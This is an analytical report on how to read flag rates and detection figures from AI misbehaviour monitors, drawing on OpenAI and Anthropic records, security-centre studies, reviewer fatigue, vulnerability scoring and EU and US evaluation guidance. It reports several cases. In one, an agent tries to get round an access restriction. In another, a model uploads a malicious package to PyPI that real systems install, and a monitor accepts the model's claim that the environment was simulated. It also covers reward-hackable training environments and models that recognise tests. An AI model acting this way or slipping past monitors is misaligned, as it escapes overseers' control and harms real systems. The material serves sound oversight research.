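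### OpenAI's records of March and October 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI reported on five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. According to the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many caused by deliberate tests, and none at the highest level.

If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, there was at most one moderate alert per 20,000 runs. This flag rate may differ from the base rate because some alerts were presumably mistaken and the monitor may have missed other cases. The deliberate tests also make it hard to tell how often agents misbehave unprompted. Those tests could help measure the monitor's sensitivity if OpenAI also counted the ones that raised no alert.

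The lack of top-level alerts puts an upper limit on their rate. With 20 million independent runs, the rule of three puts this limit at about one in 6.7 million. Dividing it by the monitor's sensitivity gives a limit on the rate of real top-level incidents. If the monitor recognised only a tenth of them, that limit would be about one in 670,000.

The monitor had flagged every case that employees reported on their own. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of cases. Flagging ten out of ten would put the monitor's sensitivity above 74%, but only for misbehaviour that employees notice without help.

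The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the traffic, and the rest was mainly in custom or local set-ups. This small share could still matter if those set-ups are riskier. If incidents were 100 times as common there, 0.1% of the traffic would contain about 9% of all incidents.

Monitoring records can be useful even when the absolute rates are uncertain. In one case, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried to get round the restriction before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that the wording of its own instructions had encouraged this, and changed it. Similar incidents then became less frequent, although they didn't stop. A comparison like this requires only that the same monitor is used before and after the change and that its error rates stay roughly the same.

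By October, OpenAI had started checking for missed incidents by reviewing a random 5% sample of the traffic that its first layer of monitoring passed as clean. Each incident found in the sample represents about 20 in all the traffic passed as clean. Even if the review finds none, that traffic could still contain about 60, because the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the expected number in the sample at about three. If the layer that reviews the sample tends to miss the same incidents as the first, the sample will look cleaner than it is.

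OpenAI also ran the system on recorded incidents. It flagged 79.6% of them at the most urgent level and about 91% at any level. Which figure matters more depends on how soon someone reads the less urgent flags. The next day may be soon enough for an agent that wrote a misleading comment, but too late for one that is deleting files.

The precision of these figures depends on the number of incidents. With 50 recorded incidents, the 95% margin of error around 79.6% would be about 11 percentage points either way, and with 500 it would be about 3.5. Readers cannot tell from either detection rate how many flags are false. When incidents are rare, that depends mostly on the false-positive rate.

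### Why recorded incidents can overstate sensitivity

An incident gets into the records because a person or a monitor noticed it, and noticeable incidents are probably easier for the next monitor to catch too. In this invented example, a company's agents cause 100 incidents, 60 of them conspicuous and 40 subtle:

| | All incidents | Share recorded | Recorded incidents | Monitor's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
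| Conspicuous | 60 | 90% | 54 | 95% |
| Subtle | 40 | 10% | 4 | 40% |

The monitor's expected sensitivity is 91% on the 58 recorded incidents and 73% on all 100 incidents. Testing on the recorded incidents introduces no measurement error, but they include only four of the 40 subtle cases.

Engineers also improve monitors by studying past incidents, so they may test a monitor on the same cases they used to improve it. Anthropic tested several monitors on its own incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but the company had introduced them after the July disclosures. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have stopped two of the three main incidents. With three cases, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is 9% to 99%.

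A set of new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the run also caught two of the three main incidents. That count doesn't reflect severity, since Anthropic considers the incident they missed, which involved Claude Mythos 5, the most worrying. In that run, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The skill scanner that identified harmful instructions and then dismissed them failed in much the same way.

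One remedy is to test each version of a monitor only on incidents discovered after engineers finished building it. Another is to look for incidents without using the monitor. On its alignment blog, OpenAI writes that "unknown unknowns" appear only when models are exposed to the full range of real use. The company has a reasoning model read conversations for signs in users' reactions that something went wrong, including problems the users hadn't noticed. These cases could provide a less biased test of other monitors. The method still depends on a user reacting, though, which may not happen when an agent works alone overnight.

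### True flags that people reject

Developers usually measure precision by asking people to confirm or dismiss flags, which treats the reviewers' decisions as ground truth even though reviewers can be wrong. In spring 2026, Anthropic checked its models' training environments, which are automated tasks with a reward for success. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Anthropic later found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

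Wrongly dismissed flags make a monitor look less precise than it is. If 60 of 100 flags are right and reviewers wrongly dismiss 15 of those, the recorded precision is 45% instead of 60%. A team that responds by raising the threshold will miss more real faults, in addition to the 15 it dismissed. Reviewing a random sample of dismissed flags again would reveal the problem. Anthropic chose to tighten its criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to improve the precision of its automated checks.

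The 10% figure is much higher than the rates for serious incidents because it is the share of training environments flagged for any of several defects, many of which do not involve a model attacking anyone.

### Flag rates in system cards

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, contain another kind of flag rate. For Anthropic's 2026 models, an investigator with access to a model's internal signals reviewed transcripts from automated audits. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 on whether the model privately treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. Scores of 6 or more meant that the internal signals were connected to a concrete decision. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the shares of transcripts that scored 6 or more: 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5,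 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

These shares depend on the judge's error rates. If it recognised 80% of real cases and wrongly gave a 6 or more to 20% of the others, the Rogan-Gladen formula would change the 43% to 38% and the 32% to 20%, widening the gap between the two models from 11 points to 18. The order of the models is more reliable than the levels if the judge makes similar errors on each model, which is not guaranteed. The shares also come from scenarios that auditors wrote, so they don't show how often the models suspect a test in ordinary use.

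cheema criticises the system card for unclear wording about how common this awareness is, and for giving little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour. The second gap makes the audit harder to interpret. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit understates its misbehaviour elsewhere. If it treats a test as a game in which nothing counts, the audit could overstate it.

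The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the classifiers that block misuse produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model is more capable at cyberattacks, and accepts that the classifiers will block some harmless requests. This follows the rule for checking flags that it makes sense to act at a lower probability when a missed case could do more harm. A block by Fable 5.1 may therefore be weaker evidence of bad intent than a block by Opus 5.

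### What OpenAI tells customers about a flag

OpenAI also offers monitoring to customers who build agents on its models. It looks for agents that misread their instructions in ways that could have serious consequences, such as transferring sensitive data or deleting something. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a flag means that someone needs to review the agent's actions, but does not establish that the user broke a rule or that the agent disobeyed. OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and advises customers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

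An alert may come without a reason, and any reason given is only a category. To find out what happened, customers have to check their own records and compare the agent's actions with the intended work. The monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before a flag appears, and stopping the conversation does not undo it.

Coverage depends on how the customer's software connects to the model. Some requests through OpenAI's Responses interface get both monitoring and automatic stopping, while others get only alerts. The system does not cover requests through the Chat Completions interface, so these never produce a misalignment alert, however the agent behaves, although other safety checks apply.

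## How false alarms and miscalibrated scores affect safety teams and regulators

Someone who gets an alert with no explanation has to decide how long to spend on it, and after fifty false alarms may spend very little time. Two of Anthropic's cases show directly that errors in AI scoring can mislead people. Reviewers dismissed correct flags on flawed training environments, and pre-release audits gave no warning before the models' attacks on real systems. But neither case shows how people's behavior changes when most alarms are false. That has been measured among security staff, volunteers searching pictures, and software registries, so the effect on AI safety teams is mainly inferred from security. The inference is strongest from the registries, whose scanners examine code packages much like agent skills, and weakest from the picture searches.

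### Analysts who expect false alarms

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's networks and responds to alarms from its detection tools. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming, and only five agreed that the tools often miss attacks. Analysts can't easily judge how often tools miss attacks, though, because they may never hear of an attack that set off no alarm.

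The 99% in the title is one analyst's remark in an interview, not a measured rate. In the survey, one participant put real threats at one in every 100 alerts investigated, and another at 50 in every 200. The samples are small, and the researchers recruited through senior managers they could reach, so the study is better evidence of how analysts reason than of how common false alarms are.

Much of what analysts call a false positive turned out to be a correct alarm that nobody needed. A tool may rightly report an outdated version of Java at a company that knows about it and has decided to keep it. Analysts called this a "benign trigger" and distinguished it from a plain mistake. In one such mistake, a database attack alarm went off whenever a customer sold a product called a "drop table", which is also a command for deleting data. A better-written rule would prevent the "drop table" alarm,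 but preventing the Java alarm takes knowledge of the company. The alarms from Cisco's scanner, which graded research skills critical for logging in to their own services, are similar to the Java alarm because the rule fired exactly as written.

Fear of blame can reduce precision. One interviewee, who worked for a contractor that monitors other companies' networks, said that most analysts are afraid not to report an alarm to the customer. They therefore pass on a great many alarms, which the customer's staff then have to sort.

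Alahmadi and colleagues open with the 2013 break-in at the American retailer Target. The company's new $1.6 million detection system caught the malware that attackers had installed to steal card data. A team in Bangalore passed the alarm to staff in Minneapolis, who did not act on it. Security staff had also switched off the system's ability to delete malicious files automatically. Distrust of alarms may explain both decisions, but nobody can tell from one case what the staff would have done with a more reliable system.

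In a field study of 12 security-centre staff, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) found that 83% of decisions about alarms were correct, although correct justifications were rare. Like a scanner's accuracy, the 83% figure means little without the share of alarms that were real. The poor justifications are a concern for anyone who uses analysts' verdicts as ground truth, because analysts who are right for the wrong reason may be wrong when the kind of attack changes.

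### Why reviewers miss rare faults

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in simulated X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners, and others in which drivers noticed fewer road hazards when hazards were rare. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, baggage screeners have missed as many as 95% of targets, though rarity may not be the only reason.

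Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that hits and false alarms usually both fall when targets are rare, which suggests that searchers demand stronger evidence before they report a target and stop looking sooner when they see none. Raising a scanner's threshold would also lower both. As *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains, some misses happen simply because people who keep answering "nothing there" can start giving that answer too quickly, and searchers can catch some of these slips if the software lets them correct their last response.

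The rate that matters to a flag reviewer is the scanner's precision, the share of its flags that are real, which is 4.3% in the registry example. Suppose the reviewer finds evidence that is ten times as likely in a faulty component as in a sound one. If half of all flags were real, the probability of a fault would be 91%, but at 4.3% precision it is 31%. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore uphold the flag in the first case and dismiss it in the second, even though the evidence is the same. This reasoning, which explains part of the rare-target effect, is sound but serves the wrong goal, because a missed fault may do far more harm than an hour wasted on a false alarm.

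Rarity also depends on how many kinds of fault the reviewer has to look for. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) used millions of searches by players of a luggage-screening game and found that detection fell steeply for the least common items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarer group included 30 of the game's 78 illegal items.

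If 4.3% of a reviewer's flags are real, the overall rate is on the safe side of that divide, but if the faults were spread evenly over 30 kinds, each kind would turn up in only about 0.14% of flags. Mitroff makes the same point about mammograms: perhaps one in 100 shows a cancer, but any particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer. The comparison with AI review is limited because a player glances at a picture for a moment with nothing at stake, whereas someone reading an agent's transcript can search the text, run the code or ask a colleague.

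Researchers have had little success reducing the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped people find rare targets was inserting short bursts with many targets and giving feedback during them, but it also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials (images with a known abnormality) did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

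An AI team might plant known faults among its flags to measure what share of real faults its reviewers recognise. A reviewer would have to catch 29 out of 29 planted faults to demonstrate a sensitivity of at least 90%.

### The precautionary case for more alarms

Under the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile, a large enough loss justifies checking flags that are almost never real. This supports those who favour a low threshold because they think one missed catastrophe outweighs any number of wasted checks. But the rule assumes that reviewers judge the thousandth flag as accurately as the first.

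To allow for tired or sceptical reviewers, let $s$ be the scanner's sensitivity and $h$ the share of real faults that reviewers recognise among the flags. The scanner and the reviewers together find a share $sh$ of all faults. Moving from a strict setting to a loose one therefore finds more faults only if

$$s_{\text{loose}}\,h_{\text{loose}} > s_{\text{strict}}\,h_{\text{strict}}$$

The registry example had a loose setting with 90% sensitivity and a strict one with 50%. If reviewers miss faults at the rates that Wolfe and colleagues measured, with values in between filled in by interpolation, the results are:

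| Setting | Flags | Real faults among them | Share that reviewers recognise | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 2,088 | 90 | 79% | 71 |
| Strict | 150 | 50 | 91% | 45 |

The loose setting still leads to more faults being found, because it flags 40 more than the strict setting and its reviewers overlook 19. With the rare-target effect, each additional fault found takes about 75 additional checks, compared with 48 if reviewers recognised every fault. At $50 a check, this raises the cost per additional fault from about $2,400 to $3,750, which is still less than the $5,000 saved by catching a malicious component in the example.

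The strict setting does better only if reviewers at the loose setting miss about half of the real faults they see. The luggage experiment gives no reason to expect that at a precision of 4.3%. But a team that has stopped opening its alerts would easily miss that many, as would a team with time for only 200 of the 2,088 alerts. The precautionary case for a lower threshold is therefore strong if a team has enough reviewers who actually read the alerts, but weak if it lowers the threshold without hiring anyone.

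The argument for tolerating false alarms also fails if the loss from a miss has no upper limit, because a team should then check all 100,000 components, flagged or not, and has no use for a scanner. A more workable version sets different thresholds for different faults, so that reviewers put up with false alarms only where a miss would do real damage. Code that might send a user's keys to a stranger would get a low threshold, and trigger phrases that are too broad would get a high one.

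Automatic responses could spare reviewers much of this work, since software can pause an agent at any hour. But Alahmadi and colleagues report that most security centres avoid any automated decision that might disrupt the business, because false alarms have eroded trust in the tools. For AI agents, this loss of trust may do more harm than the wasted hours, because a team that won't let its monitor stop a run may be left with only a record of what went wrong.

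### How many false alarms a registry will accept

Scanning PyPI, the Python package registry, for malware is the closest parallel to scanning agent skills. In *Bad Snakes*, Vu, Newman and Meyers (2023) interviewed PyPI's administrators and maintainers about what they would need from a malware scanner. Administrators considered even a false-positive rate of 0.01% too high, because so many releases could trigger an alert. Vu and colleagues then tested existing tools, including PyPI's own malware checks, and measured false-positive rates between 15% and 97%. Stricter settings lowered those rates but made the tools useless at finding malware.

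The Python package registry PyPI started a pilot of automated malware scanning in 2020 and ended it two years later because of overwhelming false positives, according to *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025). The administrators gave up scanning instead of adjusting the scanner or hiring reviewers, which should worry people who run AI registries.

Still, a false alarm rate of 0.01% is stricter than workload alone would require. Montaruli and colleagues collected 91,949 packages from PyPI in 37 days, or nearly 2,500 a day. At that volume, a 15% rate would produce about 370 false alarms a day, too many for a small team, while a 0.01% rate would produce one every four days. A volunteer could easily handle that, even if the registry published several times as many releases. The administrators seem to have wanted near certainty rather than to have calculated a limit.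 Perhaps they were thinking of the consequences when a registry mistakenly blocks or removes an innocent developer's work.

Montaruli and colleagues tuned their own detector to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ten times the rate that administrators had rejected. It found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised 2.18 false alarms, so slightly more than half of its flags were right, and reviewing the false ones took a few minutes. The malicious packages it found made up about 0.1% of all those collected. These conditions are close to those of the running example, in which the scanner needed a false-positive rate of about 0.09% for half its flags to be real. That is achievable, at least for Python packages. The detector's sensitivity in the field is less certain, because nobody read the tens of thousands of packages it did not flag.

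The same researchers tried a much looser setting at a large software company, which monitors only the packages its own developers use. They tuned the detector to a false-positive rate of 10%. Over 37 days and 1,596 packages, it raised 1.24 false alarms a day. The total of about 46 was roughly 3% of the packages, well below the rate they had tuned for. On the whole of PyPI, the same setting would produce between 70 and 250 false alarms a day. A false-positive rate that suits one team can therefore be unworkable for another, even if both use the same detector and tolerate the same number of false alarms, because that number also depends on how many packages each team monitors.

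*Bad Snakes* also describes a system that works. Outside security researchers scan PyPI's packages and report malware to the administrators. The researchers have different incentives and time constraints, so they can tolerate tools that the administrators can't. The administrators receive a short list of reports from people instead of a long list from software.

### When a severity score becomes a duty to fix

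Software vulnerability scoring is the best-documented precedent for what happens when rules are based on a score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) grades the severity of each flaw from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could use it and how much harm would follow. FIRST, the association of incident-response teams that maintains CVSS, warns against using the base score alone to measure risk.

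The payment-card industry's security standard requires many businesses that take card payments to have their internet-facing systems scanned every three months by an approved company. With a few exceptions, a single flaw with a score of 4.0 or more fails the scan, and the business has to fix it and scan again. The rule is easy to enforce because anyone can see whether a score reaches 4.0, but the result doesn't depend on whether attackers have any interest in the flaw.

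Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, tested whether fixing software flaws by CVSS score reduces risk. Using the method that linked smoking to lung cancer, they compared flaws that attackers had exploited with similar flaws, and looked at how many in each group had a high score. They found that fixing a flaw because its score was high was no better than picking flaws at random. A published demonstration attack was a much better guide to which flaws to fix, and an attack for sale on the black market was better still.

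The study's cases were detected attacks, so it shares a weakness with tests on recorded AI incidents. A flaw that attackers exploited without being detected would have counted as unexploited. This seems unlikely, though, to make a useful score look worthless.

FIRST now also maintains the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, or EPSS, which gives each flaw a probability that someone will exploit it in the next 30 days. After 30 days, anyone with records of attacks can check. FIRST did so for 139,473 flaws, using the attacks seen in the month after October 1, 2023, when attackers exploited 3,852 of them, or 2.8%. It compared two rules that a company might follow:

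| Rule | Flaws to fix | Exploited within 30 days | Precision | Share of exploited flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 | 4.0% | 82% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 | 65% | 63% |

Fixing flaws at random would have had a precision of 2.8%, so the CVSS rule's 4.0% is a small gain for a company that must fix 57% of all flaws. This fits what Allodi and Massacci found nine years earlier. The EPSS rule takes less than a twentieth as much work as the CVSS rule, but it leaves 1,417 exploited flaws unfixed, about twice as many. A cautious company might therefore prefer a threshold below 10%, and it would still be choosing that threshold on a scale that measures likelihood.

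EPSS only forecasts how likely a vulnerability is to be exploited somewhere in the world, so a company still has to work out whether it runs the affected software and how bad an attack would be. CVSS, which scores severity, can help with the second question.

AI scanners have severity scores like CVSS but no equivalent of EPSS, which estimates the probability that a vulnerability will be exploited. SkillSpector adds up severity points and prints "DO NOT INSTALL", and a company could easily write a policy that forbids any skill with that label. The label doesn't predict a specific event, so no outcome can prove it wrong. A registry could instead have its scanners estimate the probability that it will remove a skill as malicious within 30 days, and compare the forecasts with its own removals. Those records would be imperfect, especially if the registry relied on the same scanners when deciding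 what to remove, but they would give people a way to check forecasts such as 95%.

### What AI rules say about validity and uncertainty

The main European and American guidance on AI evaluation concentrates on how evaluators should work and has no rule comparable to the 4.0 threshold. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for the most capable models. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that an appendix to that chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

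A result is internally valid if it is true of the test itself, and externally valid if it holds outside it. The registry scanner's 92% precision on its test set is internally valid but does not hold in the registry. A developer who took the Code's requirement seriously would have to report the test set's base rate and explain how it differs from the base rate in real use.

The Code is less strict about the form of a risk estimate. Developers must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but they may express the result as a range of percentages or as a word such as "moderate". Only the percentages can turn out to be miscalibrated, which gives developers who want to avoid being shown wrong a reason to use words instead.

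The International Network, which brings together nine countries and the EU, has published guidance for independent evaluators on automated scoring. It recommends comparing an LLM judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample, and doing the same for any language model that scans transcripts for cheating or signs that a model knows it is being tested. It also recommends checking the judge for bias and calibration, and reporting results with standard errors or intervals. The Network suggests prediction-powered inference as one way to use the human labels.

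Following this advice would fix many of the problems described so far, but representative sampling fails when faults are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, a representative sample of 1,000 transcripts contains about one real case, so evaluators who want to know about missed faults need a stratified sample.

The guidance is also limited mostly to capability tests, such as sets of exam questions. It excludes adversarial testing, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. It also excludes tests of agents, although the Network thinks many of its practices apply to them. Most tools that score AI systems for risk do one of these excluded things. Readers of risk scores most often make mistakes in interpretation, which includes distinguishing a false-positive rate from the share of flags that are wrong.

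American guidance is voluntary as well. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced a draft, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. The draft is for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems. It recommends that they give confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov.

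In a second document, AI 800-3, NIST warned that common ways of analysing benchmark results may not measure uncertainty accurately. Its statisticians used data from 22 leading models on three benchmarks to show the advantages of generalised linear mixed models, which can allow for some questions being harder than others and for a benchmark containing only a sample of the possible questions. These statistical models account for chance better, but they can't correct for a judge that makes the same mistake on every question. An evaluator asked for an interval could therefore report a narrow one around the wrong number, as garak does when nobody has measured a detector's errors.

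A third NIST draft, described in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), more directly addresses what a buyer or regulator needs to know. It sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's goals and the real-world effects of its AI systems. NIST took comments on it until October 6, 2026. Such an assessment could use the organisation's own base rate and account for the consequences it faces from misses and false alarms, which a general benchmark can't supply.

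### Sorting AI systems by legal risk

Regulators also face uncertain base rates. The EU AI Act places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but estimates of how many systems are high-risk differ widely. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment assumed 5% to 15%. In a 2022 survey of European AI start-ups, about a third thought their systems would be classed as high-risk. The German initiative appliedAI examined 106 systems used in companies and reported in 2023 that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not. It could not classify the other 40%, so the high-risk share of its sample could be anywhere from 18% to 58%.

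These estimates cover different populations. The Commission's covers all AI systems, the start-ups' covers their own products, and appliedAI's covers uses within large companies. The estimates would still differ somewhat if they covered the same systems, because appliedAI's 40% reflects doubt about what the law means.

Suppose an authority used software to pick out high-risk systems from a register, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The share of its picks that really were high-risk would depend on which estimate is right:

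| Estimate | Share of systems that are high-risk | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, lower end | 5% | 32% |
| Commission, upper end | 15% | 61% |
| Start-ups | 33% | 82% |
| appliedAI, if every unclear case counts | 58% | 93% |

At the lower end, two in three companies that got a letter from the authority would have been wrongly picked, while at the upper end hardly any would. To find out where in this range the true figure lies, the authority would have to get lawyers to agree on the unclear cases and then classify a random sample of the register. Testing the software more thoroughly wouldn't help, because the error rates are the same in every row.

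Language models may soon do some of this legal work. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino et al., 2025) tests how well they judge compliance with the AI Act. A language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented but plausible AI systems, like those a company might submit to show compliance. Legal experts then marked whether and how each system broke particular articles of the Act. The best language models' ratings were fairly close to the experts'.

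That is encouraging for a first draft of a legal review but much weaker support for automatic enforcement. A language model wrote the excerpts and may describe violations more plainly than a company with something to hide, and the researchers decided how many violations to include. The benchmark is also small. If 60 of the 120 excerpts described lawful systems and a model flagged none of them, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 5%. At that rate, if 5% of real filings contained violations and the model caught 90% of them, about half of its flags would be false.
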